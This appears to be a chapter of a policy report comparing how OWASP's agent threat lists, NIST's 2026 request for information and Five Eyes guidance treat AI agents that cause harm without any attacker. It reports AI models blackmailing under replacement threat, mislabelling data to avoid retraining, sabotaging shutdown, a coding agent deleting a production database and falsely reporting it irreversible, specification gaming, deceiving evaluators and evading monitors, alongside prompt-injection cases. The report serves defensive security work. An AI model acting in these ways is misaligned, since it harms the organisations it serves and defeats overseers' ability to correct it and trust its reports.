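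Deterrence works less well on models. An employee who steals files risks dismissal and prison, but nobody can prosecute a model, so any legal responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that build or use it. The nearest equivalent to dismissal is replacement, and in Anthropic's study the threat of replacement made several models more likely to blackmail. In the replication, telling models that a compliance team would review their actions cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91 to 71 per cent of runs but left DeepSeek V3.2's at 94 per cent.

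A human insider also acts alone unless he finds accomplices, and recruiting them risks exposure. A company might run a thousand copies of one model. If a certain combination of goal and circumstances leads one copy to delete records, it could lead many others to do the same without communicating, so an investigator would have no conspiracy to uncover.

Copies also weaken the requirement for a second person's approval, a standard safeguard against insiders that works because the second person may well disagree with the first. Lynch and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that an accurate label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of calls. When it was told that the wrong label would have that effect,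 its error rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1 per cent of calls under the first of these prompts. The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, because the researchers had picked refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend. Still, it suggests that a company should be wary of letting a second copy of its maintenance agent approve deleting the logs, because both copies might accept the same bad reason.

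## OWASP's lists of agent threats: misaligned behaviour beside compromise

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. It is neither a government agency nor a formal standards body. NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS cover only attacks, but OWASP's lists also include harmful behaviour by an agent that nobody has attacked.

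### Why an unofficial list matters

OWASP is best known for its "Top 10" list of security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project does the same kind of work for AI. OWASP said in September 2026 that the project had more than 30,000 members.

These lists are voluntary, but people who write official guidance help to produce them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) names among the expert reviewers Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on agents, also wrote the guide to implementing the British government's code of practice on AI security. That guide is now part of a standard from the European body ETSI, according to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies recommended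 OWASP's material for threat modelling.

Companies that sell security for agents also take part, and they have a commercial interest in a long list of threats. Zenity's chief technology officer, for example, was one of the reviewers.

### Misaligned and deceptive behaviours

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, first appeared in February 2025. The December revision describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. OWASP refers readers to other catalogues, including ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, for threats that are not specific to agents.

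A security team answers six questions about its agent to find out which threats apply. One is whether the agent itself determines the steps towards its goals. If it does, as almost every agent does, the team should consider T7, "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors".

In its main table, OWASP says T7 arises when agents "develop misaligned strategies without direct malicious input", which makes the model the threat source. The agent takes a harmful or forbidden action because it reasons deceptively or misinterprets its goal. OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning and not just random error.

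Later in the same document, OWASP defines T7 differently. There, attackers exploit either prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints, so somebody outside is always involved. The two definitions conflict, but all five of OWASP's scenarios fit the one in the table, since none mentions an attacker:

- A trading agent puts profit targets above the rules and makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials.
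- An agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, by claiming to have a vision impairment.
- A drone in a military simulation treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission, with lethal results.
- An agent trades shares on confidential information about a merger.

These scenarios are more useful as illustrations of the threat than as evidence for it. OWASP says only that the drone "reportedly" acted this way, and the US Air Force officer who told the story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment. OWASP also gives no failure rates, so a team can't use the scenarios to estimate how likely such behaviour is.

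Two neighbouring entries cover attacks. In T6, "Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation", an attacker uses planted instructions or malicious tools to change the agent's goals. T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers "malicious or compromised" agents that infiltrate a group of agents.

OWASP's mitigations for T7 include training models to refuse harmful tasks, enforcing policy restrictions, keeping logs and requiring human confirmation for high-risk actions. To catch deception, it suggests checking whether an agent behaves consistently, using other models to verify its statements and red teaming. OWASP acknowledges that the threat is at an early stage and refers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI.

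Only some of these measures would have helped the company whose maintenance agent deleted the security logs to free disk space. Training the model to refuse harmful tasks would have made little difference, because freeing disk space is a harmless task. A deception detector would have missed the problem, since the agent hid nothing. Human confirmation could have saved the logs, but only if the company had classed deleting them as high-risk.

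### Ten risks, about half of which need no attacker

In December, OWASP published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a shorter list of the most critical risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos explains each entry in his presentation on NIST's website, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises the causes of the risks. The last column of the table below applies those descriptions to a case without an attacker.

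| Entry | What goes wrong | Possible without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted content changes the agent's goal | No |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials it should not have | Yes |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised component changes the agent's behaviour | No |
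| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory steers later actions | No |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | No |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Yes |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers exploit users' trust in an agent | No |
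| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Yes |

By this count, five of the ten risks can occur without an attacker. Cascading failures and rogue agents are the clearest cases. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents that trust the alert and shut systems down. An attacker could cause the false alert, but so could a hallucination.

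The other three depend more on interpretation. TechRepublic lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse. One agent can pass credentials to another by accident, although in Sotiropoulos's example an attacker then exploits the mistake. An agent can also write and run unsafe code during an ordinary task, but the summary card for ASI05 mentions only crafted prompts and poisoned inputs as triggers, so a strict reader would exclude ASI05. A more generous reader would add ASI09, because people can trust an agent too much when it is wrong.

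Sotiropoulos's examples focus on attackers much more than the definitions do. Eight of the ten involve an attack or poisoned data. The false alert could have happened with or without an attacker, and only the ASI10 example clearly has none. A team that learned the list mainly from these examples could easily think it was another list of attacks.

### What OWASP means by a rogue agent

Summaries of ASI10 disagree about what makes an agent rogue. TechRepublic describes such an agent as "compromised or misaligned", while Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* and Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* both call it "compromised" or "malicious". The difference matters because a model can be misaligned without being compromised, whereas "malicious" suggests that somebody built the agent to do harm or turned it to that purpose.

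Both versions come from OWASP. A summary card in Sotiropoulos's presentation, which carries the label "Release Candidate", refers to "compromised or malicious" agents. His slide on the entry describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised". In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate ASI10 with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

The causes and example Sotiropoulos gives show that misaligned agents are included. He names three causes: repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift", a gradual departure from the agent's purpose. Drift doesn't require an attacker, and neither did his example, a 2025 incident involving the software company Replit.

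Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that it had explicit instructions to change nothing. The agent then made up thousands of records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Sotiropoulos says the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself.

OWASP classifies the same incident differently in *Agentic AI*, listing it under "Supply Chain Attacks", which is an odd category because nobody attacked a supplier. *Agentic AI* attributes the incident to three weaknesses: the company had not properly separated its test and production systems, had given the agent tools without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and had run prompts without validating them. These weaknesses may well explain why the agent was able to delete the database, but they don't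 explain why it chose to.

OWASP can call an agent rogue without taking a view on whether it has intentions. Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and tells his audience that such behaviour is "not a Terminator Movie".

### How a rogue agent differs from a hijacked one

ASI01 covers an agent that "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker supplies the objective by hiding instructions in an email. When the user asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends the conversation and earlier attachments to the attacker.

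PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry on rogue agents covers what an agent does after its behaviour has diverged, not the initial intrusion. A hijacked goal can start the divergence, so one incident can fall under both ASI10 and the entry on goal hijacking. Because ASI10 includes compromised agents as well as uncompromised ones, an investigator can't tell from that classification alone whether to look for an attacker.

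The three versions of the log deletion show the overlap. The planted support ticket causes a goal hijack, followed by tool misuse. The backdoor belongs under supply chain vulnerabilities, and the agent's later behaviour could also count as rogue. When the agent deletes the logs only to free space, ASI10 applies if the deletion counts as departing from the agent's purpose.

Tool misuse (ASI02) may fit that last version better. Sotiropoulos's example is an agent with a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items". An attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, and it deletes them. The maintenance agent made much the same mistake without being tricked. A security team could reasonably choose either entry.

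Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring agents for drift and unexpected tool use, and treating anomalies "like insider threats". OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Under that principle, the maintenance agent might have been allowed to compress logs but not to delete them.

### The case for joining safety and security

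OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers, came out on 3 June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Help Net Security reports its main claim about organisation: separate teams can no longer handle safety and security for systems that act autonomously on production data. In AI, "safety" usually refers to harm from a system's own behaviour, and "security" to harm from attacks.

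Replit's agent had enough access to delete a live database, and it did so with no attacker involved. An attacker who hijacked the agent through prompt injection would have had the same access. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases, so the same change would contain the safety failure and close the security gap.

According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*, OWASP recommends that organisations govern, monitor and respond to misaligned behaviour and compromise together, rather than through separate risk lists and chains of responsibility.

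This argument is persuasive for containing damage, especially in the first hours of an incident. The company with the missing logs would need to suspend the agent and restore its records before it knew why they had gone. Reporting deadlines add to the urgency. According to Help Net Security, DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, gives firms four hours to notify authorities of a major incident. A firm could spend much of that time deciding which team was responsible.

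The argument is less persuasive for prevention and investigation, because some defences, such as input filters, work against only one of the two causes. A joint team would still need to tell the causes apart, so OWASP has made a better case for merging responsibilities than for dropping the distinction.

Most of the evidence in these accounts concerns attacks. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten entries in its list. Help Net Security also describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a widely used component of agent software. The backdoor was available for about three hours in March 2026, and there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. An automated attacker called hackerbot-claw had planted it, with no human direction after launch. However, the person who launched hackerbot-claw did so to attack, and was therefore still the threat source.

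The Replit case is the only one in Help Net Security's account without an attacker. A security team would need better data to decide how much to spend on each kind of failure.

Some popular design rules also assume an attacker. The researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after a single injected prompt. The rule is useful against theft, but an agent that reads only its operator's instructions and sends nothing out would satisfy it and could still delete the logs.

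Cyber Security News reports that, for highly autonomous agents, OWASP recommends kill switches, circuit breakers that halt an agent automatically, and "deterministic enforcement hooks", which are fixed checks outside the model's control. These controls apply whether or not an attacker is involved.

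## NIST's 2026 request for information: uncompromised models as a third category of risk

On 8 January 2026, a month after OWASP published its Top 10 for agents, the US government also named misaligned models as a security risk. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to secure AI agents and listed three categories of risk, including harmful behaviour by uncompromised models.

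Requests for information impose no duties. Agencies use them to gather evidence before writing guidance, and CAISI told respondents that their answers might inform its evaluations and technical guidelines.

### Three categories

CAISI set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication. It asked about the risks of putting a machine learning model inside an agent, and divided them into three categories:

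- adversarial attacks during training or use, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection
- models with intentionally placed backdoors
- uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity

CAISI's examples for the last category are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

The three versions of the deleted-logs example match these categories. The planted support ticket is an adversarial attack, the hidden trigger is a backdoor, and the agent that deleted the logs only to free disk space is an uncompromised model. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which CAISI cites, does not cover the last case.

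Some things a misaligned agent might do still fall outside CAISI's categories, because the harm has to affect one of the three properties. Deleting the logs qualifies. If the agent had instead met its target by ordering an expensive storage system through a valid purchasing account, that probably wouldn't count. The company would lose money, but its information would stay secret, correct and available. An agent that resisted being switched off would count only if it harmed information or a system in the process, for example by locking out an administrator.

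Politics may help to explain this framing. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the request was part of a Trump administration push to move NIST's AI work from evaluating existential risks to developing security practices. Misalignment is a central topic in research on existential risk, but NIST seems to have kept it in scope where it could be connected to a traditional security harm.

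### Authority and exclusions

The law didn't require CAISI to make this connection. The main provision it cites, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1(b), supports research and best practices for AI systems, "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". Since that includes safety, the limit to three properties looks like CAISI's choice of scope. CAISI also cites NIST's functions of compiling data, sharing scientific information and helping industry improve its products. All of this is research and assistance, which doesn't include ordering a company to change its agent.

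CAISI asked for comments only on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots, systems that only look up documents before answering, and general remarks on generative AI security, unless they bore directly on agents.

The request also excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate draft guidelines for AI developers. It therefore doesn't cover a criminal ordering an agent to break into a bank, but it could cover an agent that does so unasked while working for an honest customer. This is because CAISI doesn't require the threatened information to belong to the agent's operator.

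### Questions about threats in general

CAISI did not mention uncompromised models, specification gaming or misaligned objectives in any of its 24 lettered questions. The closest is question 4(b), on ways to undo "unwanted actions" by a deployed agent, but an attack can also cause such actions. Question 4(b) was one of nine that CAISI asked busy respondents to prioritise.

Little can be inferred from the questions' omission of misalignment, because they don't mention backdoors or data poisoning either. Prompt injection is the only one of CAISI's examples to appear by name. Most of the questions concern "security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" in general, and CAISI had already counted uncompromised models among those. Respondents were free to write about misalignment, but nothing prompted them to, so the small number who did is weak evidence of how seriously the others took it.

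### Prompt injection dominates the comments

*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, reports that CAISI received more than 80 substantive comments. It describes a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat. Some respondents cited attacks that adapted to existing defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Several respondents, including the AI search company Perplexity, concluded that an agent needs at least one fixed check outside the model.

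Perplexity's filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), argues that agents upset three assumptions of conventional software security: that code stays separate from data, that authority has clear boundaries and that programs run predictably. Prompt injection exploits the failure of the first, but the other two can fail without an attacker. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also notes that the models inside agents are often non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

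A fixed check works the same way whether or not there is an attacker. If a rule outside the model forbids deleting security logs, it stops both an agent acting on a planted ticket and one that is only trying to free disk space. But somebody has to foresee the harmful act and write the rule, which is easy for security logs and much harder for everything else an agent might do.

Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that voluntary NIST standards often become compulsory in practice, because courts can use them to judge negligence, and government buyers and insurers can require them. If they are right, NIST's list of threats could have consequences well beyond the agency's formal powers. A company whose agent misbehaved without an attacker might argue that the standard gave it no reason to expect this.

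Wallsten and Oh Lam list ten main takeaways from the comments, and none is about misaligned models. The closest is the last, which mentions measuring agents' reliability and updating the definition of an incident.

### When the agent had permission

Anthropic and Microsoft asked for that definition to be updated. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that both companies consider the federal definition and NIST's guide to incident response a poor fit for cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

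The deleted logs illustrate the difficulty. The maintenance agent had permission to delete files, so it arguably didn't act without lawful authority. The deletion would still count as an incident if it broke a company policy on keeping logs. Without such a policy, the company could lose its records and have trouble classifying the loss as an incident. The complaint is therefore reasonable, although the gap is narrower for organisations with detailed policies.

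The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* suggests that operators detect and stop an agent whose behaviour departs from its authorised purpose, even when its credentials and permissions are valid. By that standard, deleting the logs would be a departure if the agent's purpose was to keep the servers healthy. Whether it was a departure would be less clear if the company had only written "keep disk use below 80 per cent".

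### Misaligned agents in the filings

Two other non-profits wrote more directly about misalignment. One was the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives.

Mallah gives several reasons why ordinary monitoring would miss such an agent. It doesn't have to break in, and it has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely. It can also collect data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. An agent that understands a complex organisation well enough to be useful may also understand how the organisation monitors it, and could keep its behaviour below the level that triggers an alert.

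Mallah recommends treating an agent's steady build-up of credentials and stored information as a warning sign, even if no single action breaks a rule. He also recommends that testers watch agents covertly over long periods, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it ends. He says monitoring systems should have the authority to shut an agent down without waiting for a person. He would use a second model only as a supplement to fixed controls, since the first model might deceive it.

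Mallah's evidence comes mostly from tests. In one, by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Mallah infers that future systems will do such things more reliably, but a greater ability to resist shutdown doesn't imply a greater tendency to do it, and the later results on blackmail leave it unclear whether such behavior is becoming more or less common.

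Watching for Mallah's warning sign also wouldn't have saved the security logs, because the maintenance agent wasn't building up credentials or data. His proposal that a human authorise irreversible actions would have been more useful.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. They treat misalignment and compromise as problems that the same safeguards can catch. Reviewers can read an agent's visible reasoning for signs of either, and human approval of high-stakes actions limits the damage from both. They add that it can be hard to tell which has happened, because a faulty agent's output may be only subtly wrong and investigators can't trace the fault to a line of code.

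But they don't mention misalignment when they discuss "trusted environments", where all of an agent's inputs come from trusted people. They warn that careless or malicious insiders could introduce bad content, that online searches could let it in, and that shared memory could spread a compromise. All of these risks involve tainted input, which the maintenance agent didn't need in order to delete the logs.

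Hayum and colleagues discuss harm without an attacker when several agents interact. They cite an experiment in which only two of 15 models managed shared resources, such as a fishing lake, sustainably. They also want CAISI to study "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to keep operating without a human in charge, for instance by earning money to pay for its own hosting. Cyberautonomy may not always fit CAISI's third category. An agent that installs itself on somebody else's server clearly threatens that person's information, but one that pays for its own server may not threaten anyone's.

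### Unreliability as a security threat

Five researchers at Princeton University focused their filing on uncompromised models because they expected most respondents to concentrate on attacks and backdoors. They object that CAISI's examples cover misaligned models but not unreliable ones.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. The agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when somebody reworded a request. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong, so they had no good basis for deciding when to ask for help. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways of approaching a task. Newer models have since been released, so the results may not describe current agents.

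One of the filing's examples is an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. The researchers call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces policy inconsistently. That stretches the category too far, because although the airline may lose money or treat a customer unfairly, its information is as secret, correct and available as before. If every inconsistent decision were a security failure, security teams would be responsible for most of software quality. An agent that gave a stranger access to a customer's account on three of five attempts would be a much better example, because it would breach confidentiality.

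Their comparison with other kinds of engineering is more convincing. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat a system's own failures as a primary concern even when nobody is attacking it. An automotive standard covers cases in which a car behaves unsafely even though every component works as designed. The maintenance agent fits this description better than it fits NIST's "structural" type of threat source.

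### Hostile states and excessive permissions

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, focuses on foreign adversaries. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) report that Russia, China and Iran have already used some of the known attack techniques against ordinary language models. They expect such attacks to do more damage when used on agents, because an attacker could direct an agent's actions rather than only distort a model's answers.

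Their evidence about agents is thinner than this suggests. Their main example of a Chinese backdoor, BRICKSTORM, was in widely used enterprise infrastructure, not an AI model. They also cite a security company that found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in a marketplace for agents. They consider this finding consistent with Chinese military doctrine, but that is far from showing that China was responsible.

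Yet their main recommendation doesn't depend on there being an adversary. They argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which somebody allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They recommend an engineering method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts from the outcomes an organisation can't accept and works backwards to remove the ways they could happen. They apply it to deliberate attacks, bad configuration and "goal overreach".

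A company using this method would start from the possible loss of its logs, find that the maintenance agent could delete them, and remove that permission. It wouldn't need to decide whether a foreign spy or the agent was more likely to cause the loss. NIST's 2012 guide also allows an assessment to start from impacts. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios, so they would combine it with monitoring and human oversight.

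### What NIST did with the third category

NIST published its official summary of the comments, NIST AI 800-5, in May. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting. Their abstract doesn't mention uncompromised models, prompt injection or any other specific threat, so we can't tell from it how much weight NIST gave the third category.

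NIST could turn that category into advice most directly through its control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. NIST proposed five overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Siskind and colleagues urged NIST to hurry and to issue interim advice, because federal agencies were already deploying agents.

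Both agent overlays were still only proposals on 20 October 2026, according to the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The only outline NIST had released was for predictive AI. The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, as the request did, and will draw on the taxonomy of attacks. The page doesn't name a model's own behaviour as a threat. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) quotes a passage of the original concept paper that emphasises "model integrity, training data security, and potential misuse", and that passage doesn't name it either. NIST could still include such behaviour when it writes the agent overlays.

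NIST made more progress on identity, meaning how a system establishes which agent is acting and what it may do. Many respondents to CAISI had asked for this, including the OpenID Foundation's threat-modelling group in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The foundation maintains standards for logging in across the internet. NIST also ran a separate consultation, starting with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked how agents differ from other software and whether identity standards need to change.

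In August, NIST wrote in the first of a series of posts that many identity problems with agents had troubled the field for decades. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are high. The agent should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

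Biometric Update lists four threats behind the tenets: impersonation, stolen credentials, prompt injection and privilege creep (the gradual build-up of permissions). Privilege creep can happen without an attacker, because administrators may forget to remove old permissions. But none of the four covers harmful behaviour that originates in the model.

One of NIST's tenets comes close to naming an uncompromised model as a threat, because it separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it "decides to try". This separation would hardly be needed if agents only tried what they were permitted to do. It works whether a planted instruction or the agent's own reasoning led to the attempt, so it can also protect against an uncompromised model.

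This tenet alone wouldn't have saved the company's logs, because the maintenance agent had permission to delete them. Minimal access might have prevented the deletion. The unalterable record would at least have shown that the agent deleted the logs and on whose behalf it was running. Investigators would also need to know what the agent had read and planned to find out whether a planted ticket or the disk-space target led to the deletion. Mallah's filing calls for that kind of record, covering the agent's plans as well as its actions.

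## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026: misaligned goals and deception as cyber risks

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with five other agencies: CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. In *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically about agents, and counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages.

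The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

### Threats to agents, risks from agents

The agencies say their scope covers threats to agentic systems and vulnerabilities within them, "as well as risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". The first part could also describe the scope of NIST's taxonomy of attacks or MITRE ATLAS. The second goes beyond both because it includes risks from a model that nobody has attacked. But the agencies use "threats" here only for dangers to agentic systems, so they stop short of calling the model itself a threat source.

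They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario:

| Risk group | What it concerns | Scenario | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need | Someone compromises a minor tool of a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up | Someone compromises a component of a customer support agent and moves on to billing and refunds | Yes |
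| Behaviour | Agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable | A malicious insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs | Yes |
| Structural | Connections between agents, tools and the outside world | A planning flaw strains the system, agents pass on false outputs, and one selects a malicious or misconfigured tool | Not at first |
| Accountability | Actions that are hard to trace or explain | Several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can tell which one caused it | No |

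These groups don't correspond to threat sources. Privilege and design risks are mostly what NIST's 2012 guide would call vulnerabilities, and accountability risks are obstacles to investigating a harm. NIST also used "structural" differently, to mean equipment and software breaking down. One event can therefore belong in several groups. The deleted security logs would involve excess privilege and harmful behaviour, and also accountability if nobody could establish why the agent deleted them.

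The guidance covers ordinary unreliability under accountability, where the agencies warn that language models "quite often make mistakes" and that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts. The Princeton researchers had complained that NIST's request overlooked unreliable models. These warnings are some of what they wanted, although accountability is an odd place to put them.

### Harmful behaviour without an attacker

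The behaviour group has four parts: misaligned goals, deception, emergent behaviour and malicious exploitation. Only malicious exploitation requires an attacker.

An agent with a misaligned goal pursues its objective in a way that its developers didn't anticipate. The agencies give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates often require a reboot, which reduces uptime, so the agent disables the updates. It meets its target but leaves the system with weaknesses that the updates would have fixed. The agencies call this specification gaming.

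This can happen even with an ordinary instruction. When the agencies explain what an agent is, they give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal an agent might take from its user.

The maintenance agent that deleted the logs to free disk space made the same kind of choice, but that harm was immediate. A server without updates may run well until an intruder exploits one of its weaknesses. Both the model that created the vulnerability and the intruder who used it are then sources of the break-in. An investigator who starts from the break-in could easily identify only the intruder and never ask who turned off the updates.

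The agencies include two related problems under the same heading. An agent may take extreme or unsafe actions to reach its goal ("over-optimisation") if nobody has enforced clear limits, or it may misread an ambiguous request.

On deception, the Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated, misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. They attribute this partly to designers optimising agents to do well on key tests, which can teach an agent to adapt to the test. They say humans "would interpret" these behaviours as deceptive, which leaves open whether the agent intends to deceive.

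The guidance cites no studies on deception, so a reader can't judge how common it is. Lynch and colleagues' simulations provided some examples, but they don't show how often models deceive in ordinary use.

Emergent behaviour covers abilities that designers didn't program or expect. An agent might combine tools in an unforeseen order and turn a minor error into a major one, or several agents might interact and make the whole system unstable. This can happen even if every agent pursues the goal its operator intended.

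### Attackers in the examples

The behaviour group opens with a strange choice of scenario, because the harm in it begins with a person. A company gives an update agent broad write access to install software patches. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to.

This scenario resembles the maintenance agent's deletion, except that an insider asked for it. The threat source is the insider, who acts through the agent. The agencies describe the same pattern under privilege risks as a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a highly privileged agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. The scenario would fit better there, and the uptime agent would have been a better introduction to behaviour risks.

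The agencies also tend to use terms that imply an attacker. Their passage on "rogue agents" describes a compromised agent that spreads false information or harmful plans to others, and every cause it lists is a form of tampering or attack. OWASP's entry on rogue agents also covers misaligned ones. By October, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) used the phrase for the subject of the new US guidance on actions that agents take without instructions.

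The agencies also use "insider threat" only for a compromised agent whose legitimate access a malicious actor exploits. They don't apply it to an uncompromised agent that misuses its own access, the case that worried Mallah as well as Pistillo and colleagues.

This matters most in the advice on incident response, where the agencies recommend procedures to detect, contain and recover from "agent compromise". A company that took that term literally would have no plan for an agent that disabled updates on its own. The UK's NCSC used broader terms in its own summary of the guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to plan for agent failures, misuse and loss of control, and to consider agents that misunderstood their task or exceeded their scope as well as agents that somebody manipulated.

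The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the guidance covered the risks from malicious tools and compromised agents but left out misaligned goals and deception. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quoted the uptime example and the warnings about deception. It also mentioned that an AI agent had wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds.

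The agencies' announcements suggest that they considered such behaviour important. CISA named "emergent behaviors" among the new risks when it released the guidance on 1 May. The National Security Agency's announcement, which appears in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*, begins its list of behaviour risks with goal misalignment, specification gaming and deceptive behaviour.

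### Which practices work against which cause

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners organise their recommendations by stage (design, development, deployment and operation), not by the cause of the harm. Sorting some of them by cause gives this result:

| Practice | Against an attacker | Against an uncompromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs for malicious instructions | Yes | No |
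| Make agents prove that they run unmodified code | Yes, if the attacker changed the code | No |
| Test for specification gaming during development | Little | Yes |
| Compare the agent's current goal with the approved one | Yes, if the attack changes the goal | Only if the goal drifts |
| Compare stated intentions with observed behaviour | Yes, if the two differ | Yes, if the two differ |
| Give the agent the least privilege its task requires | Yes | Yes |
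| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Yes | Yes |

The agencies tell developers to detect specification gaming with adversarial testing and reward modelling, which means building a model that scores an agent's behaviour. They want the scores to reflect security as well as performance. The uptime agent, for example, would score lower for leaving a server without updates, even if the server kept running.

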